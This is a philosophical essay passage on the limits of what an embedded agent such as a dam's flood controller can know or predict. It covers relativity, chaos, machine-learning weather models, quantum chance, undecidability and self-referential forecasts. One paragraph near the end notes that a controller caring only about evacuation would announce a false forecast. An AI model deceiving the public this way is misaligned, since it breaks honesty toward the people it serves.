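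This solution depends on the view being unique. Lewis suggests that the gods may be unable to tell where they are looking from because they see every part of their world equally well. A controller that received data from both dams would have the same problem if nothing showed which sensors were next to its own gate. A wire that runs to only one gate would solve this, as would anything else that makes the controller's situation different from its twin's.

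Grim makes a separate argument against omniscience from first-person knowledge. He reasons that only I can know what I know when I think "I am making a mess", so no other being could know everything. Torre replies in *De Se Knowledge and the Possibility of an Omniscient Being* that on Lewis's theory there are two senses in which someone else can know what I know, and that one of them leaves room for an omniscient being. This dispute matters little for an agent that has to choose, because the agent needs to know which gate is its own but does not need anyone else's first-person knowledge.

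### Data that arrive too late

Laplace imagined a demon that knew the complete state of the universe, but he did not ask how it had obtained that knowledge. A physical agent has to gather its data, and according to relativity, no signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 km per second.

Suppose the controller wants to be certain whether a gate will hold one second from now. Anything within 300,000 km, more than three-quarters of the distance to the Moon, could affect the gate by then. Light from the edge of that region takes the full second to reach the dam, so the last of the data arrives at the same moment as the event. Looking further ahead does not help, because an event *t* seconds away can depend on anything within 300,000 × *t* km, and data from that distance takes *t* seconds to arrive, which leaves no time to make a prediction.

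The physicist Robert Geroch made the same point in *Prediction in General Relativity* (1977). He imagines an observer who sends colleagues out to record everything in a region of space at a given time. Their records are enough to determine later events near the middle of the region until signals from outside arrive, which takes about a year for a region about one light-year in size. But the colleagues cannot travel back faster than light, so by the time they have all returned, the events they could have predicted are already in the past. In the flat spacetime of special relativity, an observer can therefore never predict anything in this strict sense.

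Newton's physics sets no speed limit, so data could in principle arrive instantly. But Geroch points out that it also allows objects to arrive from infinitely far away in a finite time. Even a complete survey of space at one moment would not include them.

The result changes if the universe is closed, roughly meaning that space is finite and has no edge, like the surface of a sphere but with one more dimension. An observer who waits long enough can then receive data from all of space, and nothing remains outside to interfere. Manchak (2008), in *Is Prediction Possible in General Relativity?*, proves that an observer can predict its own future only in a closed universe. He then argues that this definition of prediction is too weak, because the observer must also know that its prediction will hold. The region it has seen could belong to many differently shaped universes, and it cannot tell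 from its data which one it lives in. Under the stricter definition, Manchak finds that prediction is essentially impossible.

Yet physicists use general relativity to make successful predictions, such as how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight. McCoy (2015), in a paper also called *Prediction in general relativity*, argues that Geroch, Manchak and others demand certainty where fallible knowledge is enough. Radiation scatters on its way to an observer, so nobody receives complete data, even about the past. Scientists fill these gaps with reasonable assumptions, and McCoy argues that they may do the same for places whose light has not reached them. They already make a similar assumption, that the laws of nature will continue to hold.

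At the dam, such an assumption usually does little harm. Suppose the controller assumes that nothing from beyond the Earth will make an unexpected difference to tomorrow's storm. The speed of light would then hardly limit its forecast, because points on the Earth's surface are at most about 20,000 km apart, and light could bring in data from all of them in less than a tenth of a second. The controller's instruments would still have finite precision, and David Wolpert has proved a further limit on predictors that belong to the world they predict.

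McCoy shows that agents can know a great deal about the future, but he does not show, or claim to show, that they can be certain of it. He quotes the philosopher of physics John Earman, who dismissed the demon's kind of prediction as belonging to a "never-never land" because real observers have to find out the facts for themselves.

### Which truths a choice needs

An agent does not need to know everything to make one choice. Once the dam's controller knows how many people each option would kill, learning how many leaves are floating on the reservoir will not change how the options rank.

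Testing truths one at a time, though, would miss those that matter only in combination. A crack in the western gate might be harmless unless a certain bolt is also loose. Learning about only one of these faults would not change the ranking, but learning about both would show that the gate is about to fail. So an agent has enough information when no further truths, alone or in combination, would change how its options rank.

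Which facts an agent needs depends on the moral standard. A promise to an eastern farmer might be irrelevant to someone who counts only deaths but decisive for someone who thinks promises bind. A consequentialist who counts every later effect of opening a gate needs far more facts than one who stops counting when the storm is over. Because relevance depends on the standard, Firth did not limit his ideal observer to the relevant facts.

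Grim's argument does not rule out meeting this weaker demand. The truths it shows to be missing are about which sets contain which truths, and they do not affect who drowns. Even in a contrived case where a saboteur will destroy the dam unless the controller correctly answers a question about one of these sets, the controller could know the answer, because Grim's argument does not show that any particular truth is unknowable.

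As the twin dams show, the lesson of the two gods affects the ranking. Full information therefore has to include who and where the agent is. But an agent can find this out, so it does not prevent anyone from knowing enough.

The one remaining obstacle is the light-speed limit. Suppose the controller plans to hold the water and open the gates by radio in four minutes. Five minutes ago, a flare erupted on the Sun. Its radiation takes a little over eight minutes to reach the Earth, so it will cut the radio link before the gates can open. The controller ought to release the water now, but no person or machine on Earth can have seen the flare yet. Earlier observations of the Sun could at best have shown that a flare was likely.

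Such cases are rare, but they invalidate the first step of the inference for any agent that relies on signals. Such an agent can gather and act on its data perfectly and still do what it objectively ought not to do. An agent that always had every relevant fact would have to know some of them before any signal could deliver them, as Laplace's demon does.

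## Forecasting from complete facts: chaos, chance and computation

Even if the dam's controller knew every fact about the present, including the flare from which no signal has yet arrived, it would still have to work out where the rain will fall and how the dam will bear the load. A forecaster with excellent data may find that tiny errors ruin the forecast, that the laws of physics give only probabilities, or that the calculation takes too long to be useful.

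### How small errors grow

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If a forecaster's measurement of the starting state is off by δ, the forecast after time *t* is off by about δe^(λ*t*). Here λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of at most Δ, the forecast stays useful for a time *T*, called the horizon:

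*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each time the starting state is measured ten times more precisely, δ is divided by 10 and the horizon extends by (1/λ) ln 10, or about 6.6 days, however hard the improvement is to achieve. Measuring it a million times more precisely therefore adds about 40 days.

A simple rule shows why. The rule is to multiply a number between 0 and 1 by 10 and drop the digit in front of the decimal point. Starting from 0.314159, this gives 0.14159, then 0.4159, then 0.159. Each step moves the next digit to the front, so someone who knows only the first six digits of the starting number can predict the leading digit after each of the first five steps, but not after the sixth.

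Someone who knows every digit can forecast any step. Chaos therefore limits agents with finite precision, but not an agent that knows the exact state, because if δ is 0, there is no error to grow. According to Quanta Magazine, a demon might forecast the weather 50 years ahead, but only if it knew the present down to every beat of every butterfly's wing. Laplace's demon has such knowledge by definition, but no physical agent could have it, because storing a number with endless digits would take unlimited memory. *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?* (Vastola, 2020) cites estimates by the physicist Seth Lloyd according to which any physical system of finite size has a finite memory.

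### Lorenz's finite horizon

The horizon formula sets no final limit, since better instruments always extend the forecast. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz went further, proposing that certain fluids that obey deterministic laws are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". In such a fluid, within a fixed time, two almost identical states become as different as two picked at random, and making the initial difference smaller does not lengthen that time.

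The reason is that small eddies, or whirls of air, change faster than large ones. An eddy behind a house lasts seconds, while a storm system lasts days. An error in the smallest eddies quickly spoils the forecast for eddies twice as large, then more slowly for eddies twice that size, and so on up to the storm system.

A simplified calculation shows why the total time can be finite. In many turbulent flows, an eddy's speed is proportional to the cube root of its size *L*. The time it takes to turn over is its size divided by its speed, so it is proportional to *L*/*L*^(1/3) = *L*^(2/3). Halving the size therefore multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If an error takes a time τ to reach the largest eddies from those half their size, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies takes

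τ + 0.63τ + 0.63²τ + 0.63³τ + … = τ/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ

If τ is five days, for example, the horizon is about 13.5 days. An observer who measures every eddy down to a thousandth the size of the largest can forecast for 99% of that time. Measuring even smaller eddies, short of perfection, would add only about three hours.

The sum is finite only because each term is smaller than the one before. If eddies of all sizes took equally long to turn over, the sum would be τ + τ + τ + …, which grows without limit, and better measurements could extend the forecast indefinitely. Which case applies depends on how fast a flow's energy falls as the wavenumber *k* rises, where a higher *k* means smaller eddies. The sum is finite for an energy spectrum proportional to *k*^(−5/3) and infinite for a steeper one proportional to *k*^(−3).

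*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* identifies the main weakness of Lorenz's model as his use of equations for two-dimensional flow while emphasizing results for a −5/3 spectrum at the scale of weather systems. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) say the observed spectrum is close to −3 for features larger than about 400 km and close to −5/3 for smaller ones. The −3 range adds a limited number of terms to the sum, and the remaining terms still shrink, so the total stays finite. Durran and Gingrich (2014) note that later studies with more sophisticated turbulence models confirmed Lorenz's finite limit. But their own simulations suggest that errors in the large-scale flow often degrade regional forecasts more than errors spreading up from the smallest eddies.

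Individual storms can't be forecast nearly as far ahead as the general pattern of the weather. Selz and Craig describe a widely used three-stage account of how tiny errors grow. In the first stage, they grow in areas of rising, raining air and scramble the positions of the clouds within 6 to 12 hours. If the storm above the dam is of this kind, a controller with superb instruments may still have to give the two valleys even odds the evening before. It should then hold the water, even though one of the releases would kill nobody.

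### Testing the two-week limit with machine learning

Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting large-scale weather at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. In more recent simulations, the limit is about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 days in the tropics.

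These estimates come from models that solve the equations of physics. Since about 2022, researchers have also built models that learn from decades of weather data how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. These models often forecast better than the physics-based ones, using a tiny fraction of the computation. It is less clear whether errors grow in them as they do in the real atmosphere.

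Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, compared the AI model Pangu-Weather with a physics-based model called ICON. They ran sets of forecasts whose starting states differed by a thousandth of the uncertainty in real weather data, and measured the variance between the forecast winds. In ICON the variance grew extremely fast at first. In Pangu-Weather it grew only 3.1-fold in three days, leaving it about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. If Pangu-Weather's behavior were realistic, there would be no limit to how far ahead the weather could be predicted. Selz and Craig considered this a defect of the model.

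In their 2026 paper, they tested six machine-learning models against ICON. At ICON's finest resolution, the spread grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. Some of the machine-learning models showed no fast growth. In others the spread grew faster at first, but the growth came from numerical noise and had no connection with rain. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth disappeared when the researchers ran the models on a different type of processor.

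Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts, and reported that the models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. The evidence is clearest for the version of NeuralGCM they tested. At a scale of about 400 km, its forecasts began with less than a tenth of the spread in a physics-based system and did not catch up. The other three models began with about as much spread as the physics-based system, so their spread had little room to grow at that scale. All three studies used forecasts starting on 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America. The forecasts covered the whole globe and therefore many kinds of weather, but more dates would make the results firmer.

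Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*: training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so a model learns their average effect on large-scale weather but not how errors spread from them. They tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, using 12 neural networks of identical design. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. A network trained on all the variables at the shortest time step showed rapid error growth much like the toy atmosphere's, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

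They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks with different time steps. The network with the 24-hour step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour network's errors grew faster, more like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. So a model's good forecasts aren't evidence that the atmosphere lacks a butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that disagreement with a physics-based model doesn't by itself prove a machine-learning model wrong.

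Vonich and Hakim used machine learning to challenge the two-week limit. They took 732 forecasts by the model GraphCast, two for each day of 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, calculated how changes to the starting values would affect the error, adjusted those values slightly to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in weather data. When they fitted the starting values to 14 days of weather, the error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. They then fitted 61 forecasts to 32 days of weather. By the usual standard, these remained useful for 27.5 days, and they were still detectably better than the unadjusted forecasts at 33 days.

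Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the later weather to find the starting values. The adjustments also partly compensate for GraphCast's own flaws. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting values into Pangu-Weather, the four-day error fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. They accept both limitations. They claim only that such starting values exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in real time.

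Vonich and Hakim take their results as a sign that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly. One reason for doubt is that in the forecasts fitted to 14 days, errors after day 14 grew about as fast as in an ordinary forecast. We would expect this if the fitted values contained information about those 14 days but no special information about what came later. They note, however, that the starting values amount to only about 1.6% of the data to be matched over 32 days, and that the average adjustment makes physical sense. But small errors also don't grow fast in GraphCast, so we can't tell from its success how much such growth matters in the real atmosphere.

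### Quantum chance

Chaos would not stop an agent that knew the exact state of the air from predicting the weather, but quantum mechanics might. On standard interpretations, the wave function describes a physical system completely, yet it gives only the probability of each possible measurement result. For example, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one hour has a probability of ½ of decaying within the hour. Two such atoms can be in exactly the same state, yet one may decay in that time while the other does not, and an observer who knew every fact about both atoms beforehand could not have predicted which one would decay. On these interpretations, Laplace was wrong to think that probability only ever measures ignorance.

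Chaos can amplify a quantum event until its effects are noticeable. Suppose the controller knows the exact state of the atmosphere, but which valley the storm hits depends on quantum events that have not happened yet. If the storm is equally likely to hit either valley, the controller ought to hold the water, even though one of the releases will turn out to have been better. The controller has reasoned perfectly from every present fact, but it has still not done what it objectively ought to do. To be sure of doing that, it would have to know the future without calculating it from the present.

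Other interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic. In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. Vastola points out that a demon that knew the wave function of the whole universe and could solve its governing equation would know the wave function at every other time. Small errors would not grow, because the equation is linear. But the forecast would include both branches where the storm hits the eastern valley and branches where it hits the western one. Releasing the water east would kill 100 people in the first group of branches and nobody in the second, so the controller would still have to weigh the two results. Vastola adds that a demon inside the universe could not observe the wave function directly and would have to make measurements, which disturb what they measure.

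In 1952 David Bohm proposed a deterministic theory with only one world, in which every particle always has an exact position and the wave function guides its movement. Anyone who knew the positions exactly could calculate when the atom would decay. But the theory also implies that agents inside the world can't find out the positions precisely enough to improve on the usual quantum probabilities. A controller at the dam would therefore face the same odds as on the standard interpretations, even though an outside observer like Laplace's demon could foresee where the storm would break.

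### Questions that no procedure can answer

Even in a deterministic world, an agent that knows the laws and has exact data and unlimited computing power may be unable to answer some questions about the future. The argument starts from a 1936 proof by the mathematician Alan Turing that no procedure can correctly determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

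To see why, suppose such a procedure existed. A programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which runs forever if the program it is given would stop, and stops if that program would run forever. If the contrary program is given its own description, it stops if and only if it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so the procedure cannot exist.

In 1990 Cris Moore, then a graduate student at Cornell University, designed an imaginary pinball machine that can run any computer program. Quanta Magazine describes it as a box, open at the bottom, in which a ball bounces between bumpers. The endless digits of the ball's starting position hold the program's input. The bumpers shift these digits back and forth, much as multiplying by 10 does, and their arrangement determines which program runs. The ball leaves the box when the program stops. No procedure can determine for every program whether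 it will stop, so none can determine for every arrangement of bumpers whether the ball will ever leave, however precisely the agent knows the ball's position.

Researchers have since found undecidable questions elsewhere in physics. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no general method can determine, from a description of a material's particles, whether the material has a spectral gap, which is the energy needed to lift it out of its lowest energy state. Their proof uses an imaginary material, made of a grid of quantum particles, that has a gap or lacks one depending on whether a certain program stops. In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas similarly designed an idealized fluid in which no general method can determine whether a floating object will ever reach a particular region.

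These results are less damaging to forecasting than they may seem. They rule out a method that works in every case, but theorists may still be able to calculate the spectral gap of copper. They also depend on infinities, such as a starting position with endless digits or an infinite grid of particles. A real object contains a finite number of particles, and Quanta reports the view that an agent could in principle understand it completely by listing all its possible configurations. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge, calls the results profound but says they "ultimately have no implications for humans". Moore disagrees, and other physicists argue that science can't do without infinite models. Meteorologists, for example, treat the ocean as a continuous fluid because nobody can track its molecules. But a useful approximation may have properties that the real thing lacks, so the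 success of these models doesn't show that questions about real oceans are undecidable.

The undecidable questions about the ball and the duck also have no time limit. Nobody has a general method for finding out whether the ball will ever leave the box, but anyone who knows its exact position can find out whether it will leave within a thousand bounces by calculating them. Most practical questions do have a time limit. The dam's controller, for example, needs to know whether the gate will hold until morning. Undecidability would matter more for a moral theory that counts all the effects of an act, however distant.

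Turing's proof also applies only to step-by-step procedures. An agent that could survey infinitely many steps at once would know whether the ball leaves. Many physicists, though not all, think even a demon couldn't calculate this way.

### Forecasts that take too long

A more common problem for physical agents is that calculations take time. *Laplace's Demon* (2014), a post on a computer science blog, points out that a forecast for *T* days ahead is useless if it takes more than *T* days to compute. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible when the only way to find out what it will do is to work through every step. A simulation of such a process is useful for forecasting only if it runs faster than the process itself.

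Weather forecasters already face this problem. For their 2023 study, Selz and Craig used ICON to compute five three-day forecasts at a resolution of 2.5 km. These took 1.3 million core hours (hours of work by one processor core), or about 260,000 per forecast. If the work could be shared perfectly, each forecast would take almost 11 days on 1,000 cores, finishing over a week after the weather it predicted, but less than three hours on 100,000 cores. The five Pangu-Weather forecasts took only 16 core hours in total, but they did not reproduce the rapid growth of small errors.

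Faster computers help only up to a point. Vastola cites Lloyd's estimates that physical systems have a maximum speed at which they can process information, and that simulating the history of the universe since the Big Bang would take about 10^120 operations. No computer inside the universe could do this and then forecast what comes next.

### Sixty yes-or-no decisions

Choosing takes computation even after the forecasting is done. Suppose the controller must make 60 yes-or-no decisions before the flood, such as whether to evacuate each of 60 villages. There are 2^60 possible plans, or about 10^18. A computer that assessed a billion plans per second would take more than 36 years to assess them all, and each further decision would double the time. With 400 decisions there are about 2.6 × 10^120 plans, which is more than the number of operations in Lloyd's estimate for the history of the universe.

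A logically omniscient agent would see the best plan at once. Other agents have to look for structure in the problem. If evacuating one village has no effect on the others, the controller can decide about each village separately, and 60 comparisons are enough. The problem is harder when decisions interact, for instance because the villages share one rescue team. Suppose the team has ten hours and can help the people in three villages.

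| Village | Hours needed | People saved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 66 |
| B | 5 | 50 |
| C | 5 | 50 |

The team can save 100 people by going to villages B and C. A natural rule, though, is to start where the team saves the most people per hour, which is village A, with 11 compared with 10 in each of the other two. After A, only four hours are left, which is too short for either B or C, so the rule saves 66 people. The controller could know every number in the table and still choose the worse plan because it used a quick rule instead of comparing the combinations.

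Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem. When the times are small whole numbers, the controller can solve it by going through the villages one at a time and recording the most people the team could save in one hour, two hours and so on up to ten. Each entry needs only a comparison between two earlier results, so 60 villages take about 600 comparisons instead of 10^18. This method becomes too slow when the quantities are very large or have many digits. Nobody knows a method that is always fast and exact for such cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

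Moral theories based on rules can raise the same difficulty. Finding a plan that keeps all of the controller's promises can be much harder than checking whether a particular plan breaks any. Suppose the controller has made hundreds of promises like "I will warn the mill, keep the east gate shut or send a boat". Keeping one promise may rule out some ways of keeping another. Deciding whether any plan satisfies them all is a version of the satisfiability problem, which is at least as hard as the knapsack problem. A theory with a few simple prohibitions is easier to follow, because the controller can reject forbidden acts one by one and choose any plan made up of the rest.

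An agent that can't find the best plan in time may still find a good one. For the knapsack problem, rounding the numbers of people makes the calculation fast, and the agent can choose the rounding to guarantee a result within 1% of the best. But suppose some pairs of villages can't both evacuate because they need the same bridge, and the controller wants to evacuate as many villages as possible. Unless the hard problems above have fast solutions, no fast method can guarantee evacuating even 1% of the maximum number of villages in every network.

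Even a guarantee of coming within 1% of the best plan allows serious mistakes. If the best plan would save 1,000 people, the chosen plan could leave ten of them to drown.

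## Predicting a world that contains the predictor

A flood forecast affects how many people are at home when the water comes, so the dam's controller has to predict residents who listen to its warnings. Its calculations therefore help cause what happens next. It is an embedded agent, meaning it is part of the world it reasons about. Some forecasts are impossible for any embedded agent, even one with unlimited computing power.

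### A machine that does the opposite

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box takes in a prediction of which light it will flash, and then flashes the other one. Such a counterpredictive device is easy to build. Nothing about it is random, so Laplace's demon should be able to predict which light will flash. But if the demon has to feed its prediction into the box, the prediction will be wrong whichever light the demon picks. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

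Michael Scriven gave a well-known version of the paradox in 1965. In his version, the person being predicted has the same information as the predictor and reasons equally well, so she can work out the prediction without being told and do the opposite. Scriven concluded that the predictor's information must imply either a false prediction or none at all, and that human behavior is therefore essentially unpredictable.

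Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that Scriven confused what the information implies with what a predictor inside the world can deduce from it. Suppose such a predictor must print at noon whether a machine will choose 0 or 1 an hour later. The machine reads the printout and always chooses the other number, so either prediction will be wrong.

Yet everything here is determined. If the predictor is built to print 0 whenever it finds no solution, it will print 0 and the machine will choose 1. Anyone can work this out, including the predictor. But the predictor can't print the correct answer, because if it printed 1 the machine would choose 0. An observer outside the universe can correctly predict 1, because its prediction is not a physical event and the machine can't react to it.

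Rummens and Cuypers conclude that determinism guarantees predictability only from outside the universe. Inside it, the laws and the initial state already fix both the prediction and the action, so requiring the two to match adds a condition that may not hold. The paradox is therefore not evidence against determinism. It is also not evidence of free will, because a few lines of code can make a machine do the opposite of any prediction it is given.

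Other philosophers had thought the outcome depends on whether the predictor or the machine calculates faster. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a prediction must come some time before the event to count as one, which gives a fast enough machine time to respond. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* also denies that the paradox puts determinism in conflict with computability, arguing that every universal predictor is too slow to predict its own actions.

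*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) is more critical of determinism. It compares a determinism that no failed prediction could count against to the belief that God has an encyclopedia of all events that only God can read. On this view, the paradox does not refute determinism, but determinism without actual predictability is too weak to threaten anyone's freedom.

### What stops the predictor

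One of Ismael's two reasons why an embedded predictor fails is that it can't have all the data. In Newton's physics, a list of past events settles the future only if the list is complete, because one more object could change the forces. The predictor can't confirm that its list is complete, because the facts it collects never include the fact that there are no others. In special relativity, some of the events that help settle the outcome are too far away for their signals to have reached the predictor, like the solar flare that cut the dam's radio link.

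Her other reason is that the prediction is one of the causes of the outcome. To predict the box, the predictor must first know what it will predict. Once it knows this, it has to change its prediction and start again.

Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects to the first reason by pointing out that a predictor could guess the missing facts. He imagines a researcher, Avi, who has guessed the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe at some past moment. Her colleague Trey builds a counterpredictive box, calculates what her guess implies the box will do, and feeds in the result. If Trey calculates correctly and the box works, Avi's guess must be wrong, and changing it wouldn't help. Dorst finds this mysterious because the past has already happened, so it seems she should be able to guess it correctly.

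Dorst's solution is that the laws of nature are only a summary of everything that happens, as a melody is made up of its notes. Avi's guess and Trey's box are among those events, so they help determine the laws. Dorst concedes that this seems to require a future that does not yet exist, which is hard to reconcile with relativity. He also reports that Garrett and Joaquin see nothing to explain, because they think a perfect predictor and a working box contradict each other.

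The case is less mysterious than Dorst suggests. In a deterministic world, the past state Avi is trying to guess also determines her guess. If she had guessed differently, the past would have been different too, so she is not repeatedly missing a fixed target. Whichever explanation is right, better data would not help a predictor that has to show its prediction to the box.

### Wolpert's theorem

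David Wolpert has proved a limit that does not depend on contrary machines. In Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, the starting point is the set of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of nature allow. An inference device is anything that has two features in each of these histories:

- **A setup**, which is how the device is configured. For a computer, this includes its data, its program and the question it has to answer.
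- **An answer**, which is either yes or no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.

A device can answer a question reliably if some possible setup gives the right answer in every history in which the device has that setup. To predict a quantity such as tomorrow's water level, the device needs such a setup for each possible level, to answer questions like "Will the level be 40 meters?"

The theorem is that every inference device has at least one yes-or-no question it can't answer reliably. The proof uses the question "Will your answer be no?"

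1. The true answer is yes in every history in which the device answers no, and no in every history in which it answers yes.
2. Suppose that some setup guarantees the right answer, and consider any history in which the device has that setup.
3. If the device answers yes in that history, the true answer is no. If it answers no, the true answer is yes. Either way it is wrong.
4. So no setup guarantees the right answer.

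A question can be troublesome without mentioning the device. In a deterministic world, a "yes" on the display at noon leads to one set of possible states of the universe next week, and a "no" leads to another. The question "Will next week's universe be outside the set that 'yes' leads to?" therefore has the same true answer as "Will your answer be no?", even though it may sound like a question about the positions of air molecules.

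The proof assumes only that the device is part of the universe and must answer yes or no. A device that may stay silent can avoid a wrong answer, but it still fails to give the right one. The proof does not rely on chaos, quantum chance or slow computers. In Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), the limits also apply to agents that can send signals faster than light. The device fails even if its programmer has loaded the correct answer into its memory. The same reasoning applies to instruments that observe the present and to records of the past.

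But the theorem rules out very little. Wolpert proves that for any single question with more than one possible answer, there could be a device that answers it reliably. One device may therefore be able to answer the question that another cannot. The theorem doesn't rule out the dam's controller knowing where the storm will break or how many people each release would kill. Wolpert calls some of his proofs about Laplace's demon "almost trivial" and says the interest is in what they imply. In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says the basic point always seemed "pretty obvious" to him, and he doubts that Laplace would have disagreed.

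An embedded agent can still make predictions that include itself, as long as it allows that they could be wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that assign a probability to each of many possible universes, which include the agent's own actions, and revise these probabilities as they act and observe. Each agent then has a self-model, which predicts what it will do next, and an environment model, which predicts what it will observe afterward.

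### Two predictors in one world

Wolpert's method also shows a limit on what two agents can know about each other. In *New proof reveals fundamental limits of scientific knowledge*, Marshall (2018) explains this using two scientists, Bob and Alice, both with unlimited computing power. Bob has to predict what Alice will think, and Alice has to predict what Bob will not think. They cannot both succeed on a yes-or-no question, because Bob's answer would have to be the same as Alice's and Alice's would have to be the opposite of Bob's. The proof assumes that how one of them is set up does not restrict how the other can be set up. Wolpert also proves that a universe can contain at most one device with a certain stronger ability to predict others, and jokingly calls this the "monotheism theorem".

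This matters at the dam if somebody is working against the controller. Suppose the controller must release water into one of the two valleys, and a saboteur moves a camp of 100 people into whichever valley he predicts it will flood. The controller wants to know where the camp is so that it can flood the other valley. If the saboteur always predicts correctly, the controller can't know this, however much else it knows. With a camera in each valley, the controller could see the camp, which has to be in place before the water comes, and flood the other valley, so the saboteur could no longer predict reliably.

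### Announced forecasts that come true

Most forecasts have too little effect on their subject to make themselves false. Rummens and Cuypers note that an astronomer can calculate Jupiter's orbit without worrying about the gravitational effect of doing the calculation. Ismael contrasts forecasts of the tides with forecasts about people, since published election forecasts affect who votes and stock traders react to each other's predictions.

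A public forecast can be right even when people react to it. Two 1954 papers showed how, one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts and one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on social events in general. In both, the forecaster takes into account how people will respond to a forecast and looks for one that will still come true. In mathematics, such a value is called a fixed point, a number that a function leaves unchanged.

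Suppose the controller announces that a share *p* of the residents will drive out of the valley before the flood. More residents stay at home when they expect more people on the road, so the share that actually leaves is 0.9 − 0.6*p*.

| Announced share | Share that leaves |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 0.36 | 0.684 |
| 0.5625 | 0.5625 |

The controller finds the self-fulfilling forecast by solving *p* = 0.9 − 0.6*p*. This gives 1.6*p* = 0.9, so *p* = 0.5625. It does not have to endlessly revise its forecast by predicting the reaction, then the reaction to that prediction, and so on.

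Such a forecast exists whenever the response is continuous, so that a small change in the announcement never causes a sudden jump in the share that leaves. The true share can't be lower than the announced share when the controller announces 0, or higher when it announces 1, so the two must be equal at some point as the announcement rises from 0 to 1. The 1954 papers rely on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which generalizes this argument to several quantities at once.

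There may be no correct forecast if people's response to it changes abruptly. Suppose everyone leaves if the announced share of people leaving is below one half, and otherwise nobody does. A forecast below one half is wrong because everyone leaves, and any other forecast is wrong because nobody does. The box with two lights has the same problem because it can't flash a color halfway between red and green.

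A large crowd may be easier to predict than one contrary person. Suppose a controller announces what share of 1,000 drivers will leave, and each driver leaves only if that share is below a personal threshold. The thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each driver switches abruptly from leaving to staying when the announced share reaches their threshold, but if the controller announces that half will leave, half of them do.

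Rummens and Cuypers think a self-referential forecast has a solution only in exceptional cases. This seems too pessimistic. A solution always exists when the response is continuous. Even a yes-or-no action can depend on a yes-or-no forecast in only four ways. It can be yes regardless, be no regardless, match the forecast or reverse it, and a solution exists in every case except the reversal.

When people do whatever a forecast says they will do, more than one forecast can be correct. If residents will all leave when told that everyone is leaving, and all stay when told that nobody is, either announcement will be correct, and the controller can't determine from the facts which one to make. Ismael points out that in such cases a predictor is free to choose the forecast whose effects it prefers.

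A false forecast can do more good than an accurate one. Suppose 1,600 people live in the valley, and when the controller announces that a fraction *p* of them will leave, a fraction 0.9 − 0.6*p* actually does. If the controller announces 0.5625, the forecast is accurate and 900 people leave. If it falsely announces that nobody will leave, 1,440 do. A controller whose only goal is to get people out would lie, while one that treats honesty as a constraint would give the accurate forecast or tell people to leave without giving a number.

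The contrary box flashes green if the controller predicts red, and red if it predicts green. The controller therefore can't announce a correct prediction, but it knows what each announcement would cause, which is what it needs to choose well. If the green light would open an escape gate, for example, the controller can make it flash by predicting red. The paradox of predictability therefore weakens the inference about perfectly informed agents less than it first seems to. It prevents an agent from stating certain truths in certain places, which is a moral failure only if the agent had a duty to state them.

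### Keeping the forecast secret

The controller could also write down its prediction without showing it to anyone. The prediction then doesn't affect what the box flashes, so it can be correct. The same applies to the residents, as long as the controller predicts what they will do without hearing a forecast.

Secrecy works only if nothing reveals the prediction indirectly. If the controller sends ten buses, residents can estimate how many people it expects to have no car. A forecast that never affects the controller's actions can't be revealed this way, but the controller gains nothing from it. Secrecy also doesn't help against Scriven's contrary person, because she calculates the prediction herself. It doesn't help with Wolpert's question, because the true answer depends on what the device concludes, whether or not anybody sees it.

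Secrecy also has a moral cost, because the people who might upset the forecast are often the people it could save.

### The paradox of omniscience

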